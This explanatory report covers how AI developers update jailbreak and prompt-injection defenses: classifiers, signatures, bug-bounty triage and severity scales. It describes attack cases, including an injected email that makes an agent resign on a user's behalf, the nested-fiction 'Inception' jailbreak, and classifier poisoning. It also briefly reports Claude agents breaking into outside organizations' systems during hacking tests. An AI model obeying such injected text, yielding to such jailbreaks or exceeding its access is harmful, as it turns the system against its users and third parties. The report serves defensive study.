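# Speed and Review in Updating the Safety Defenses of Deployed AI Systems

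## What gets updated, and what a hasty or a late update costs

Companies that offer AI models to the public, such as Anthropic with Claude and OpenAI with ChatGPT, add safeguards to those models. These are meant to stop people from using a model to write malware or plan a weapon, and to protect ordinary users from outsiders who try to turn an AI system against them. The safeguards sometimes fail. In *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection*, Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe a defense they built at the technology company Cisco, and say they know of no detection system that attackers can't bypass under some conditions. So developers keep changing the defenses while the product is in use, as antivirus companies do. Each change has to come quickly, because the attack keeps working until it arrives, but it also needs review, which takes time.

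### The attacks

A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to open a neighbor's front door without a key, but give the instructions when asked for a technically accurate burglary scene in a novel. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow thing, but a *universal jailbreak* works across a whole class of harmful requests. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) treats universal jailbreaks as the main danger where weapons are concerned.

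The attacker in a jailbreak is the user, while *prompt injection* usually comes from someone else. That person hides instructions in material an AI system reads, such as a web page, email or file, to make the system act against the wishes of its user or developer. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling the recruiter's AI system to approve it for interview.

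Many AI systems now work as agents, using tools such as a browser or a mailbox to carry out tasks over many steps. An *agent exploit* is an attack that makes such a system take a harmful action. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) demonstrates one that the company's own automated attacker found. The attacker planted an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, followed its instructions, and resigned on the user's behalf.

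### The layers of defense

Part of the protection is in the model itself, which developers train to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training that includes jailbreak attempts, so that the model refuses these as well as direct requests.

*Safety classifiers* are separate AI models, usually smaller than the main model, that check requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. Anthropic runs them on every request to Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, and may pass a blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it (a *fallback*). A *false positive* occurs when a classifier blocks something harmless, as when one meant for biological weapons blocks a question about what someone's blood test results mean. A *false negative* occurs when a classifier misses something harmful, as when someone gets ransomware by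 calling it a backup tool. Developers can reduce one kind of mistake by accepting more of the other. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block a band of requests that are probably harmless, the *safety margin*, so that fewer harmful ones pass.

Fixed rules are simpler. A *signature* is a pattern that a security product matches against files or traffic to recognize a known attack. A mail filter, for example, might delete every message containing the exact wording of a familiar lottery scam. Swanda and colleagues write signatures for prompts that follow a known template. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that Anthropic compares digital fingerprints of uploaded images with databases of known child abuse material. Such rules work well on exact copies but are weak against language. David C warns against relying on lists of bad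 phrases because an attacker can reword them in infinitely many ways.

Other checks apply to accounts. OpenAI can suspend an account, or put it on a stricter setting under which the model refuses more, and it gives vetted researchers wider access. Developers also monitor conversations after the fact. These offline monitors can be slower and more thorough than a live classifier, but Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) acknowledges that they don't let the company step in right away.

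For agents, the permissions on tools matter at least as much. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) lists several safeguards, including letting the agent work without being logged in to the user's accounts, having it pause for confirmation before a purchase, and running its code in a sealed environment. David C would put most of the effort into these permissions. A filter has to recognize the attack to stop it, but an agent without access to the user's bank account can't empty it, whatever the injected text contains.

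### What changes in minutes and what takes weeks

| Defense | What a change involves | Typical time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signatures and blocklists | Writing or editing a rule | Minutes to make, longer to test |
| Account restrictions | Changing a setting | Minutes |
| Standing instructions given to the model | Rewriting a text | Minutes to make, longer to test |
| Tool permissions | Switching off a tool, or redesigning how the agent uses it | Minutes for the switch, weeks for a redesign |
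| Safety classifiers | New examples, retraining, testing | Often 1 to 10 days; several weeks for a thorough rewrite |
| Training to refuse | A new version of the model | Weeks or more |

The times in minutes are rough estimates for changes that require no training. The figure of 1 to 10 days comes from Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report, which allows weeks to months for attacks that need an entirely new kind of defense. The longer figure for classifiers comes from Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), which describes how staff spent several weeks rewriting the rules behind one classifier, consulting experts and retraining the classifier.

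A new classifier takes time to test as well as to retrain. Engineers can run a new signature over past prompts and see exactly which ones it would block, but a retrained classifier is less predictable and may start blocking content unrelated to the attack that prompted the change. Swanda and colleagues therefore release signatures quickly as a stopgap and take days to weeks to release a new classifier, first running it alongside the old one on live traffic without letting it block anything.

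### The steps of an update

1. **Report.** A researcher, a customer or the developer's own monitoring turns up an attack that works.
2. **Triage.** Staff check whether it is real, new and serious, and send it to the people who can fix it.
3. **Deadline.** They decide how long the fix may take, given how much harm the attack allows and how many people know of it.
4. **Fix.** Engineers write a signature, change a setting or retrain a classifier. For retraining they often have a language model write many variants of the observed attack (*proliferation*).
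5. **Vetting of data.** They check the examples behind the fix for anything an attacker may have planted.
6. **Testing.** They run the new version against known attacks and against ordinary requests.
7. **Release.** They give it to a small share of users first and keep the old version ready.
8. **Later correction.** They loosen whatever turned out to be too broad.

In practice the steps overlap, and a signature may be deployed before anyone has started work on the classifier. Under time pressure, teams are tempted to cut vetting and testing, because the fix will usually block the reported attack even without them.

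### Three ways to fail

An update can arrive too late. *Proactive Hardening of LLM Defenses with HASTE* (2026) starts from the premise that new attack patterns appear before anyone can update the defenses by hand. How much harm a delay does depends on the kind of attack. Anthropic assumes in its 2025 report that an amateur trying to build a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. On that assumption, which the company calls uncertain, a fix within ten days would still block most of the project. The resignation letter attack took only one email. More attacks like that are completed each day before the fix, and the fix doesn't undo them.

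An update can also block too much. Faulty updates from antivirus companies, including McAfee in 2010 and CrowdStrike in 2024, have disabled customers' computers on a large scale. The damage in AI has been milder so far. Anthropic's emergency fix for Fable 5 in June 2026 flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, measured the trade-off in a test that OpenAI reports in its Astra system card. With its safeguards on, GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio wanted refused, compared with 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. Astra was a new model and not a rushed patch, but a rushed patch involves the same kind of trade-off and leaves less time to measure it.

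The remaining danger is *poisoning*, in which an attacker plants crafted samples in the data the developer uses to update the defense. Rapid updates learn from attacks collected in the wild, so strangers write some of the training data. *Rapid Poison* (2026) demonstrates an attack that makes the updated classifier block harmless requests containing the word "ChatGPT". An update like that could arrive on time and stop the reported jailbreak, but also add the flaw the attacker intended.

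### Why small error rates matter

Blocking too much is a more serious failure than it sounds. Nearly everyone who uses an AI model is harmless, so even a low rate of mistaken blocks can affect many people.

A hypothetical but plausible service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier, which most people would call excellent, catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest. Each day it stops 95 harmful requests, lets 5 through, and blocks about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless ones. Only about one block in 106 is correct.

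Now suppose a hurried update raises the false positive rate to 1%. The classifier still stops 95 harmful requests, but it blocks about 100,000 harmless ones.

| Share of harmful requests caught | False positive rate | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests blocked | Correct blocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 0.1% | 95 | about 10,000 | 1 in 106 |
| 95% | 1% | 95 | about 100,000 | 1 in 1,054 |
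| 83% | 5% | 83 | about 500,000 | 1 in 6,025 |

The last row uses figures from *Security Assessment and Mitigation Strategies for Large Language Models* (Onitiju and Vakilinia, 2026), which reports a defense with 83% average detection accuracy, taken here as the share of attacks caught, and "only 5% false positives". That false positive rate would mean half a million wrongful blocks a day on this service, though it may look fine on a test set where half the prompts are attacks.

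A hurried update would presumably catch more harmful requests. Suppose it raises the catch rate from 95% to 99% but also raises the false positive rate from 0.1% to 1%. The service then stops four more harmful requests a day and blocks 90,000 more harmless ones, or 22,500 for each extra catch. If the four were requests for spam, the update would do far more harm than good. If they were steps toward a biological weapon, a developer might reasonably accept the extra false positives, at least for a few weeks. A fallback makes each false positive less harmful, since the user still gets an answer, though a weaker one.

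Developers can also improve this tradeoff by running two checks in sequence. OpenAI uses a fast classifier to pick out conversations on sensitive topics and a slower reasoning model to decide which responses to block. In the invented service, a fast check that flags 1% of harmless traffic, followed by a slow one that clears nine in ten of those flags, brings the false positive rate back to 0.1%. However, a harmful request now gets through if either check misses it. Two checks that each catch 97.5% of harmful requests catch about 95% together, provided their mistakes are unrelated.

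Low false positive rates are also hard to verify. Swanda and colleagues point out that errors in labeling harmless data must be rarer than the false positive rate a developer is aiming for. If one in 200 prompts in the "harmless" test set is really an attack, the developer can't use that set to determine whether the classifier has reached a rate of 0.1%.

### Why antivirus and bug bounties are fair comparisons

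Antivirus companies have faced the same problem for decades: new attacks appear every day, almost all files are harmless, and customers suffer when an update is wrong. Swanda and colleagues model their system on malware protection because neither can promise immunity and both depend on responding fast. Bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws, involve the earlier steps of an update, in which staff must judge a stranger's report and fix the flaw before others exploit it. Anthropic has adopted this practice for universal jailbreaks, and ran its pre-launch program with HackerOne, which manages bounties for software firms.

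Attacks on language models differ from software bugs in two ways. First, a software bug can often be fixed for good. In SQL injection, for instance, an attacker types database commands into a web form, and programmers can prevent this by making the database treat everything typed there as data. David C argues that prompt injection may never go away entirely, because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. OpenAI also thinks a full solution is unlikely. Second, jailbreaks usually have variants, so a lab that fixes a reported jailbreak has blocked that attack and perhaps its close variants.

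The defenses also differ in where they run. A lab's classifier runs on the lab's own servers, so staff can withdraw a bad update for everyone at once. An antivirus update runs on customers' machines, and if it stops a machine from starting, a correction may be unable to reach that machine. Labs therefore have a reason to accept somewhat more risk in a quick release than an antivirus company should, as long as someone is watching the false positives and is ready to switch back.

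## Receiving and sorting reports: bug bounty triage applied to jailbreaks

Many updates start with a report from someone outside the company who says that an attack works. Software companies that run bug bounties have a fairly standard routine for sorting such reports.

### How triage works

Suppose a customer of an online shop changes the last digit in the web address of an invoice, sees a stranger's invoice, and reports it. At *intake*, the customer fills in a form with the exact steps and what an attacker could gain from them, and someone confirms that the report has arrived. Staff then look for *duplicates*, since another customer may have already reported the flaw and most bug bounty programs pay only the first person to report it. Next they try to *reproduce* the flaw by following the steps with two test accounts. If the wrong invoice appears, they check the *scope*, the published list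 of what the program covers. A flaw in the payment page, for example, may be the payment company's responsibility. They then *route* the report, with a severity rating, to the programmers in charge of invoices. Finally, the shop *replies* to the customer and pays.

HackerOne has advised its clients to send a first reply within five business days and finish triage within ten. Most reports don't earn a bounty. Meta said in November 2025 that it had received about 13,000 reports that year and paid for almost 800, or roughly 6%. The share that described a real flaw was probably somewhat higher, because a duplicate report can describe a real flaw and still earn nothing.

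### The end of curl's bounty

A bug bounty program can function at 6% if bad reports take little effort to reject. Language models have made bad reports much easier to write but no easier to reject. The best-documented case is curl, a free tool that transfers data to and from web addresses and runs inside a huge number of other products.

Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, started its bug bounty with HackerOne in April 2019 and announced its end in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). The bounty worked well for a long time, paying more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. But in July 2025 Stenberg wrote that only about one report in 20 described a genuine vulnerability. About two reports arrived each week, and three or four of the seven people on the security team looked at each one, often for half an hour and sometimes for as long as three hours. Even at half an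 hour per person, the team spent 30 to 40 hours for each genuine vulnerability, nearly all of it on the other 19 reports.

Stenberg classed about a fifth of the reports as "AI slop", meaning plausible text about flaws that don't exist. About three-quarters were neither slop nor genuine. Some of those may have been AI text good enough to pass as a person's, but many were presumably ordinary mistakes, so AI made an existing problem worse.

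Stenberg tried milder measures first, according to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software. He added a form requiring reporters to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Bans failed because a banned reporter could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. The project ended the bounty at the end of January 2026. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, it explained that the money gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". The project still accepts reports, but it no longer pays for them or helps researchers collect rewards elsewhere.

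A ban on AI would have been a mistake even if Stenberg could have enforced it. He knows of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that led to fixes, according to a Swedish news report excerpted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, a blog post that collects sources on the decision. The post also quotes his May 2026 comments on Anthropic's offer, made through the Linux Foundation, to give open-source projects access to its latest model. The offer gave maintainers a way to look for flaws themselves a few months after curl stopped paying outsiders to do it.

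Ending a bounty removes the financial motive for bad reports, though people may still send them hoping to be credited with a discovery. It doesn't reduce the volume of good ones. In April 2026, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026) described a seemingly endless deluge of reports to open-source projects from researchers using language models, while maintainers used similar tools to write the fixes. Companies have backlogs too. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the security firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard from Anthropic for connecting AI assistants to other systems. By late November, the five flaws the firm had made public had fixes, but many of the dozens it had reported privately did not. Publicity might have led to faster fixes, or the firm might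 have waited for fixes before going public, as is customary.

### How noise delays the real reports

Suppose a team can triage ten reports a day. If nine arrive, most wait only briefly. If twelve arrive, the backlog grows by two a day, and after 30 working days a new report waits six days behind 60 others. A lab that can retrain a classifier in three or four days would then spend longer getting to the report than fixing the problem.

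Reporters exaggerate the severity of their findings because they know that staff want to read the most serious reports first. Stenberg told LWN that every report comes in labeled critical. Yet the most recent curl vulnerability that the project rated high dates from October 2023, according to a passage from Stenberg that Simon Willison quoted on his weblog in May 2026 (Willison 2026). Every vulnerability since then was rated low or medium. Staff therefore have to read a report to learn how urgent it is, which is much of the work that sorting by urgency was supposed to save.

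### Deposits, reputation, closed programs and screening

Programs have considered or tried several ways to reduce the noise, and all of them make things harder for honest newcomers.

A refundable *deposit* is the simplest deterrent. Suppose a program pays $1,000 for a valid report and asks for $50 up front, which it keeps if the report is worthless. Someone who submits AI-generated reports, of which one in 200 is valid, can expect to win $5 per report and lose almost $50. A newcomer who is right one time in four can expect to win $250 and lose about $38. Based on these figures alone, the deposit deters only the first person, but it can also keep out newcomers who don't have $50 to spare, can't send it abroad, or don't trust the program to judge fairly. Stenberg considered the idea in 2025 and thought it too hostile for a project that wants to be open to everybody. He also pointed out that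 neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect the money.

Checking *reputation* helps with banned reporters who return under new names, because a new account has no record, but it also affects honest beginners. HackerOne lets a program require a minimum score, based on how a person's earlier reports turned out, and gives people below it a limited number of trial reports. That seems a reasonable compromise for ordinary software bugs, but it is less suited to jailbreaks, where a good finder may be a novelist or a chemist who has never reported a bug.

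*Closed programs* admit only people whom the company has chosen. OpenAI ran its 2025 bounties for biological jailbreaks this way, inviting testers it already trusted and taking applications from others. The reports are likely to be good, and the company can share sensitive test questions with people who have signed an agreement. But an outsider who stumbles on a jailbreak can't collect a bounty for it. The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026) reports that some people already keep new jailbreaks secret so that companies won't block them.

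*Automated screening* uses a model to reject bad reports before a person sees them. Suppose 1,000 reports include 50 real ones, and the model rejects 90% of the bad reports and 10% of the real ones. Staff then read only 140 reports but lose five real ones. Most teams would accept that loss, but the lost reports are more likely to be badly written or oddly structured, and beginners write more of those. There is also some doubt about whether a language model can detect another model's reports of nonexistent flaws, since both models may judge the same false description plausible.

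Screening should work better for jailbreaks than for software flaws in one respect, because a lab can automate the test. A person checking a claimed flaw in curl may need to compile a particular version and read the code for an hour. With a claimed jailbreak, a program can send the prompt to the model a hundred times and use a classifier to check the answers, so a report with no working prompt would fail within minutes. Deciding what the answers mean is the hard part.

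### Why jailbreaks are harder to sort than bugs

**Results vary from run to run.** The shop's invoice page shows the wrong invoice every time, but a language model picks its words partly at random. The security firm SpecterOps notes in *This One Weird Trick* (2025) that the same prompt sent 15 times can produce 15 different answers. If a jailbreak works one time in five, a triager who tries it once has an 80% chance of seeing a refusal and closing the report as false. With five tries, the chance of missing the jailbreak is still 33%, and it takes 14 tries to bring that below 5%.

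The same arithmetic applies when staff check whether a fix has worked. If the old prompt fails 20 times in a row, the jailbreak might still work about 14% of the time (at that rate, a run of 20 failures happens about one time in 20). An attacker who can retry freely would then probably succeed within ten attempts. Labs can run hundreds of tries, and they probably should before they close a report.

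Reports should include the exact model version, the full conversation and the number of tries, because any of these can explain why a triager gets a different result from the reporter. Even with these details, the triager may be testing a different system if the lab has changed a classifier since the report arrived.

**There is no clear line between duplicate and distinct jailbreaks.** Two people who report the invoice flaw have found the same mistake in the same code, so one repair resolves both reports. If one person gets burglary instructions by asking for a scene in a novel and another by asking for a stage play, they may have found one weakness or two, and there is no line of code to compare. The practical test is whether the same fix stops both, but a lab can't check that until it has retrained the classifier, which may be a week after the second person wanted an answer.

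A bounty program that pays only for the first version of a jailbreak discourages people from reporting the variant that gets past the fix, which is often the one the lab most needs to see. If the program pays for every variant, people will use language models to generate them in bulk. A sensible compromise is to pay for a variant only if it still works after the fix is released, though this makes honest finders wait for their money.

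Language models may also increase the number of true duplicates. In an exchange quoted by Lang (2026) on the same mailing list as Stanley's message, Jacob Bachmeyer argued that people who ask a language model similar questions will get similar answers, so maintainers should treat any flaw found this way as already public. If he is right, the second report of a jailbreak is useful even though it earns no bounty, because it suggests that others have found the attack too. A triager who simply closes the report as a duplicate loses that information.

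Some old jailbreaks also work against new models. 0DIN, a bounty program for AI flaws that Mozilla launched in 2024, keeps a collection of jailbreaks reported to it. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, writes that 130 of them worked against Anthropic's Opus 4.7, 91 against Opus 4.8 and 11 against Fable 5 on the day of its launch. The decline is encouraging, but the last figure is a minimum because testing stopped when Anthropic suspended access to the model. A lab would be wrong to treat any of those 11 as a duplicate of a closed report, because each one worked against the new model.

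**One jailbreak can work on many companies' systems.** The CERT Coordination Center, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, helps researchers report flaws that affect several vendors. The center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes Inception, a technique in which the user asks the AI to imagine a fictional scenario and then a second scenario inside the first, where the safeguards don't apply. Almost the same wording worked on eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot. No single company could fix the flaw in all eight, and a researcher without a coordinator would have had to report it separately to eight programs with different rules.

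**People disagree about what counts as harm.** The harm is easier to recognize in an ordinary software flaw, such as one that exposes a stranger's invoice. When the Coordination Center sent its findings to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, the company replied that this was a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural vulnerability. The Center's page lists DeepSeek among the services that Inception affects, but the vendor's own entry on that page reads "Not Affected". Both entries make sense if the Center was recording whether the jailbreak worked and DeepSeek was answering whether it counted as a security flaw.

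Similar arguments broke out over Fable 5 in June 2026. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a jailbreak shortly after the launch and that Anthropic said it wasn't a real one. That month Anthropic showed the security expert Katie Moussouris a White House report on a claimed jailbreak. She told *The Atlantic*, in a passage Willison reproduced, that Fable had refused to review some deliberately insecure code for security issues but had agreed when asked to fix it. Some manual steps followed. She thought the model was working as intended, since fixing code is what defenders do.

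That is a fair reading, but the same conversation could also help an intruder. Anyone who compares the repaired code with the original can see where the flaws were, and Anthropic acknowledges that attackers sometimes build exploits by studying a security patch. A triager who sees only the prompt and the answer can't tell whether the conversation helped a programmer or an intruder, so the program's rules have to specify in advance how to classify such reports.

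### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google pay for

Jailbreaks are among the AI flaws that companies most often exclude from their bug bounty programs. The three large American labs differ in what they exclude, and they change their terms often enough that any description of them needs a date.

| Program | Accepts | Excludes | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, universal jailbreak bounty (May 2025) | Universal jailbreaks of its weapons classifiers | Narrow jailbreaks | Up to $25,000 |
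| Anthropic, HackerOne program for Fable 5 (2026) | Possible ways past the cybersecurity safeguards | Getting the model to reveal its standing instructions | None stated at launch |
| OpenAI, biological jailbreak bounties (2025) | A universal jailbreak that gets answers to a fixed set of questions | Anything else; open only to accepted applicants | $25,000 for the first full success |
| OpenAI, safety bug bounty (March 2026) | Agent exploits that work at least half the time, among other abuse | Ordinary jailbreaks | Varies |
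| Google, AI bounty (October 2025) | Agent exploits and leaks of private data | Jailbreaks and other problems with what the model says | Up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |

In their public bounty programs, OpenAI and Google are most willing to pay for the flaws that most resemble software bugs. For example, if hidden text in a calendar invitation makes an assistant unlock someone's front door, the attack has a victim and a clear test of whether it worked. Google asks people to report offensive or dangerous answers through the product's feedback button instead of through its bounty program.

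OpenAI's requirement that an exploit work at least half the time keeps triagers from spending time on flukes, but it may be too strict. An injection that works one time in five would not qualify, yet an attacker who emailed it to 1,000 users could expect to hijack about 200 of their agents if every agent opened the message.

Paying only for universal jailbreaks, as Anthropic did in 2025, keeps the queue of reports short and directs researchers to the most dangerous failures. But it can also mean a lot of unpaid work. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes a January 2026 result in which testers spent over 1,700 hours on one of Anthropic's defenses and found narrower jailbreaks but no universal one (CNAS 2026). A bounty only for universal jailbreaks would have paid none of these testers, and those who found the narrower jailbreaks would have had little reason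 to report them.

Anthropic's program for Fable 5 is broader because researchers can submit any potential cyber jailbreak. They can check what qualifies in the company's list of what the classifiers are supposed to block. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. The classifiers should always block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware. For now, they should also block risky work that professionals do legitimately, such as breaking into a client's network to test it. They let through some lower-risk activity, such as scanning public systems, but block a large part of it as a safety margin. They aren't meant to block ordinary defensive work, such as debugging.

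These groups help a triager judge whether a report is valid. If a trick gets Fable 5 to write ransomware, the report is clearly valid. If it gets Fable 5 to debug a web page after the classifier wrongly blocked the request, the researcher has only worked around a false positive. Fraud without malware, cheating in games and automated ticket buying fall outside the cybersecurity classifiers, although other classifiers cover some of them. Revealing the model's standing instructions doesn't count either, since Anthropic publishes them.

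Reports of jailbreaks that find vulnerabilities are awkward to triage because Anthropic wants to block the model from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, while letting it find the easier ones. A triager who receives such a report has to give the same code to competing models and check whether they find the flaw too. A jailbreak that was in scope in June may be out of scope by December because a rival has released a better model, even though Fable 5 hasn't changed. A researcher who waits months for a reply could therefore lose a valid claim, so the program should judge each report against the models available when it arrived.

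### The complaint about Inception

On December 5, 2026, the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr published a complaint from an unnamed researcher who says that Anthropic doesn't answer emails about its mistakes (*Anthropic*, 2026). In July he had described seven jailbreaks, found with collaborators from the CERT team at the Software Engineering Institute. He reported the two that worked on Claude to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". A few days before the company's stock market debut on November 19, he tried one of them, Inception, again and says that exactly the same prompts still worked.

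The researcher is almost certainly David Kuszmar, whom the Coordination Center credits with reporting Inception. In *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*, an *IEEE Spectrum* article dated July 14, Kuszmar (2026) described jailbreaks that worked on nearly all major language models and called for slower deployment. If he is the researcher, the history is longer than the complaint suggests, because the Center notified Anthropic on March 6, 2025, about 20 months before the retest.

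Kuszmar has a point about the prompts. It is normal for a variant to get past a fix, but a lab that has the exact wording of an attack can write a signature for it in minutes. He argues that even a basic blocklist would have caught this one. It would also be easy to keep every resolved jailbreak on file and run it against each new model. If Anthropic did that here, the complaint is hard to explain.

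There are innocent explanations for part of it. "Resolved" may have meant that the attack stopped working on the Claude model of the time, and a later model may have become vulnerable again, which 0DIN's figures suggest is common. A short check could also have missed a jailbreak that seldom works. Or Anthropic may have decided that Inception didn't matter much, since the Coordination Center rated both of its jailbreaks as low severity on their own. The outputs that iGuRu.gr lists range from recipes for firebombs and methamphetamine to advice on enriching uranium, which differ greatly in how much they help and how much harm they could do. They come from all seven jailbreaks and several companies' models, so the list doesn't show which of them Claude produced.

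The complaint also connects the jailbreak to Claude agents that broke into outside systems. It presumably means the incidents described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published in July 2026, in which Claude models gained access to the systems of three organizations. Those incidents happened during tests of the models' hacking ability, so they have little to do with whether a user can talk Claude into giving dangerous instructions.

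The charge that Anthropic stayed silent is harder to judge. In April 2025 the Coordination Center had no statement from Anthropic, but it had none from OpenAI, Google, Meta, Mistral or X either, so Anthropic was no worse than its competitors. If Anthropic marked the reports resolved, it did at least process them. No public reply from Anthropic to the December complaint is known, and the only evidence that the prompts still work is the researcher's word. Transcripts showing the model version and the number of attempts would settle most of the dispute. Anthropic could prevent similar disputes by telling reporters which model versions a fix covers and how many times staff reran the prompt before closing the report.

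## Rating severity and setting the deadline

Whether Anthropic was late in fixing Inception depends on how serious the jailbreak is. Nobody would expect staff to work through a weekend over a flaw that the CERT Coordination Center rated low in severity. If the same prompts had produced working ransomware, 20 months would be indefensible. People in software security have spent two decades developing ways to set deadlines based on severity, and some of their early methods worked badly.

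### From severity scores to due dates

Most software companies rate a flaw with the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (CVSS), which gives it a score from 0 to 10. The base score depends on features of the flaw itself, such as whether an attacker can reach it over the internet, whether they need a password, and how much they could read, change or shut down. Scores from 7 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9 or more are critical. The invoice flaw in the online shop, which lets any logged-in customer read strangers' invoices but not change them, would get about 6.5, or medium.

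The simplest way to set deadlines is to attach one to each severity band. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which can give binding orders to civilian federal agencies, did this in 2019. Agencies had 15 days to fix critical flaws on systems reachable from the internet and 30 days to fix high ones. But the base score measures how bad an attack could be, regardless of whether anyone is carrying it out, and attackers use only a small share of published flaws. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, cites research that found choosing flaws by CVSS alone was no better than choosing them at random. It also describes a newer score that estimates the chance of exploitation within 30 days, which can give a team the same protection with an eighth of the work.

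In 2021 CISA started the *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* catalog, a list of flaws that it knows attackers are using, and gave each flaw a due date. Most dates were two or three weeks away, but a few were one or three days away, which the security firm runZero calls "a little mysterious". Agencies had to report their progress, but CISA didn't penalize those that missed a date, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* (2026).

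A new directive replaced both sets of rules on June 10, 2026. *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that agencies no longer have to use CVSS. Instead they answer four questions: whether the flaw is in the catalog, whether strangers can reach the affected system from a public network, whether an attacker can reliably automate the attack, and whether the attack would give the attacker total or only partial control. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists the deadline for every combination of answers.

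| System | Attack can be automated | Control gained | Deadline if in the catalog | Deadline if not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 3 days |
| Public | Yes | Partial | 3 days | 14 days |
| Public | No | Total | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 14 days |
| Public | No | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| Internal | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 60 days |
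| Internal | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| Internal | No | Total | 14 days | Next major upgrade |
| Internal | No | Partial | 14 days | Next major upgrade |

Agencies never get more than 14 days to fix a flaw that attackers are already using. For other flaws, the deadline depends largely on whether the system is public or internal. If an attack is easy to automate and gives total control, an agency has 3 days to fix a public server but 60 days to fix an internal one, so it can gain 57 days by taking the server off the internet. The directive allows this, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* (2026), from the law firm Covington. Similarly, an AI lab can respond to an agent exploit by switching off the agent's browser, then take weeks to redesign how the agent handles web pages.

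Agencies check for intruders because a patch rarely removes someone who has already broken in. CISA's guidance gives them two hours after a flaw joins the catalog to work out whether it needs this check. Within a day they should save any evidence that would be lost when a computer is switched off, and then patch. A report on what the attackers did is due within three days. Labs would do well to copy this process. After confirming a serious jailbreak, staff can search stored conversations for people who used it before it was reported, because a new classifier does nothing about the answers those people already have.

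It is too early to say how well the new deadlines work, since agencies don't have to meet them in every case until about December 7, 2026. Agencies have already faced short deadlines, though. On Tuesday, October 27, *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on flaws in the web programming language PHP that could let attackers take over a server without a password. Patching in general has been slow and incomplete. *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it* (Heaton, 2026) cites Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which found that organizations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in the catalog and that the median time to patch rose from 32 days to 43. Most of those organizations were presumably under no order from CISA, but 43 days is a long time to leave open a flaw that attackers are known to use.

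### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In June 2026, AI companies had no common way to rate jailbreaks. Anthropic complained that developers couldn't agree on which findings to fix first and that governments had no standard for when to step in. At the start of July, the company published an early draft of the *Cyber Jailbreak Severity* (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking, and staff score each one on four axes.

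| Axis | High score | Low or zero score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused | Nothing beyond what existing tools provide |
| Breadth of capability gain | The same technique works on many targets and kinds of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | It works on the first or second try, with little skill | It needs skilled prompting and many retries |
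| Discoverability | It is public, or easy enough to find that it might as well be | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential |

The capability axis measures how much hacking expertise a jailbreak gives the attacker, and the weaponization axis measures how little skill in prompting language models the attacker needs to use it. A jailbreak that takes great skill to operate but produces work that would impress a professional hacker scores high on capability and low on weaponization. If only an expert could separate the good output from the useless, the capability score is lower because the attacker still has to supply the expertise.

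Staff add the four scores, and the total gives one of five levels:

- **CJS-0:** none, or "informational"
- **CJS-1:** low
- **CJS-2:** medium
- **CJS-3:** high
- **CJS-4:** critical

Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below, so adding levels is like adding logarithms: it multiplies the underlying numbers. Multiplying makes sense here because the harm from a jailbreak is roughly the harm one use can do times the number of people who can use it.

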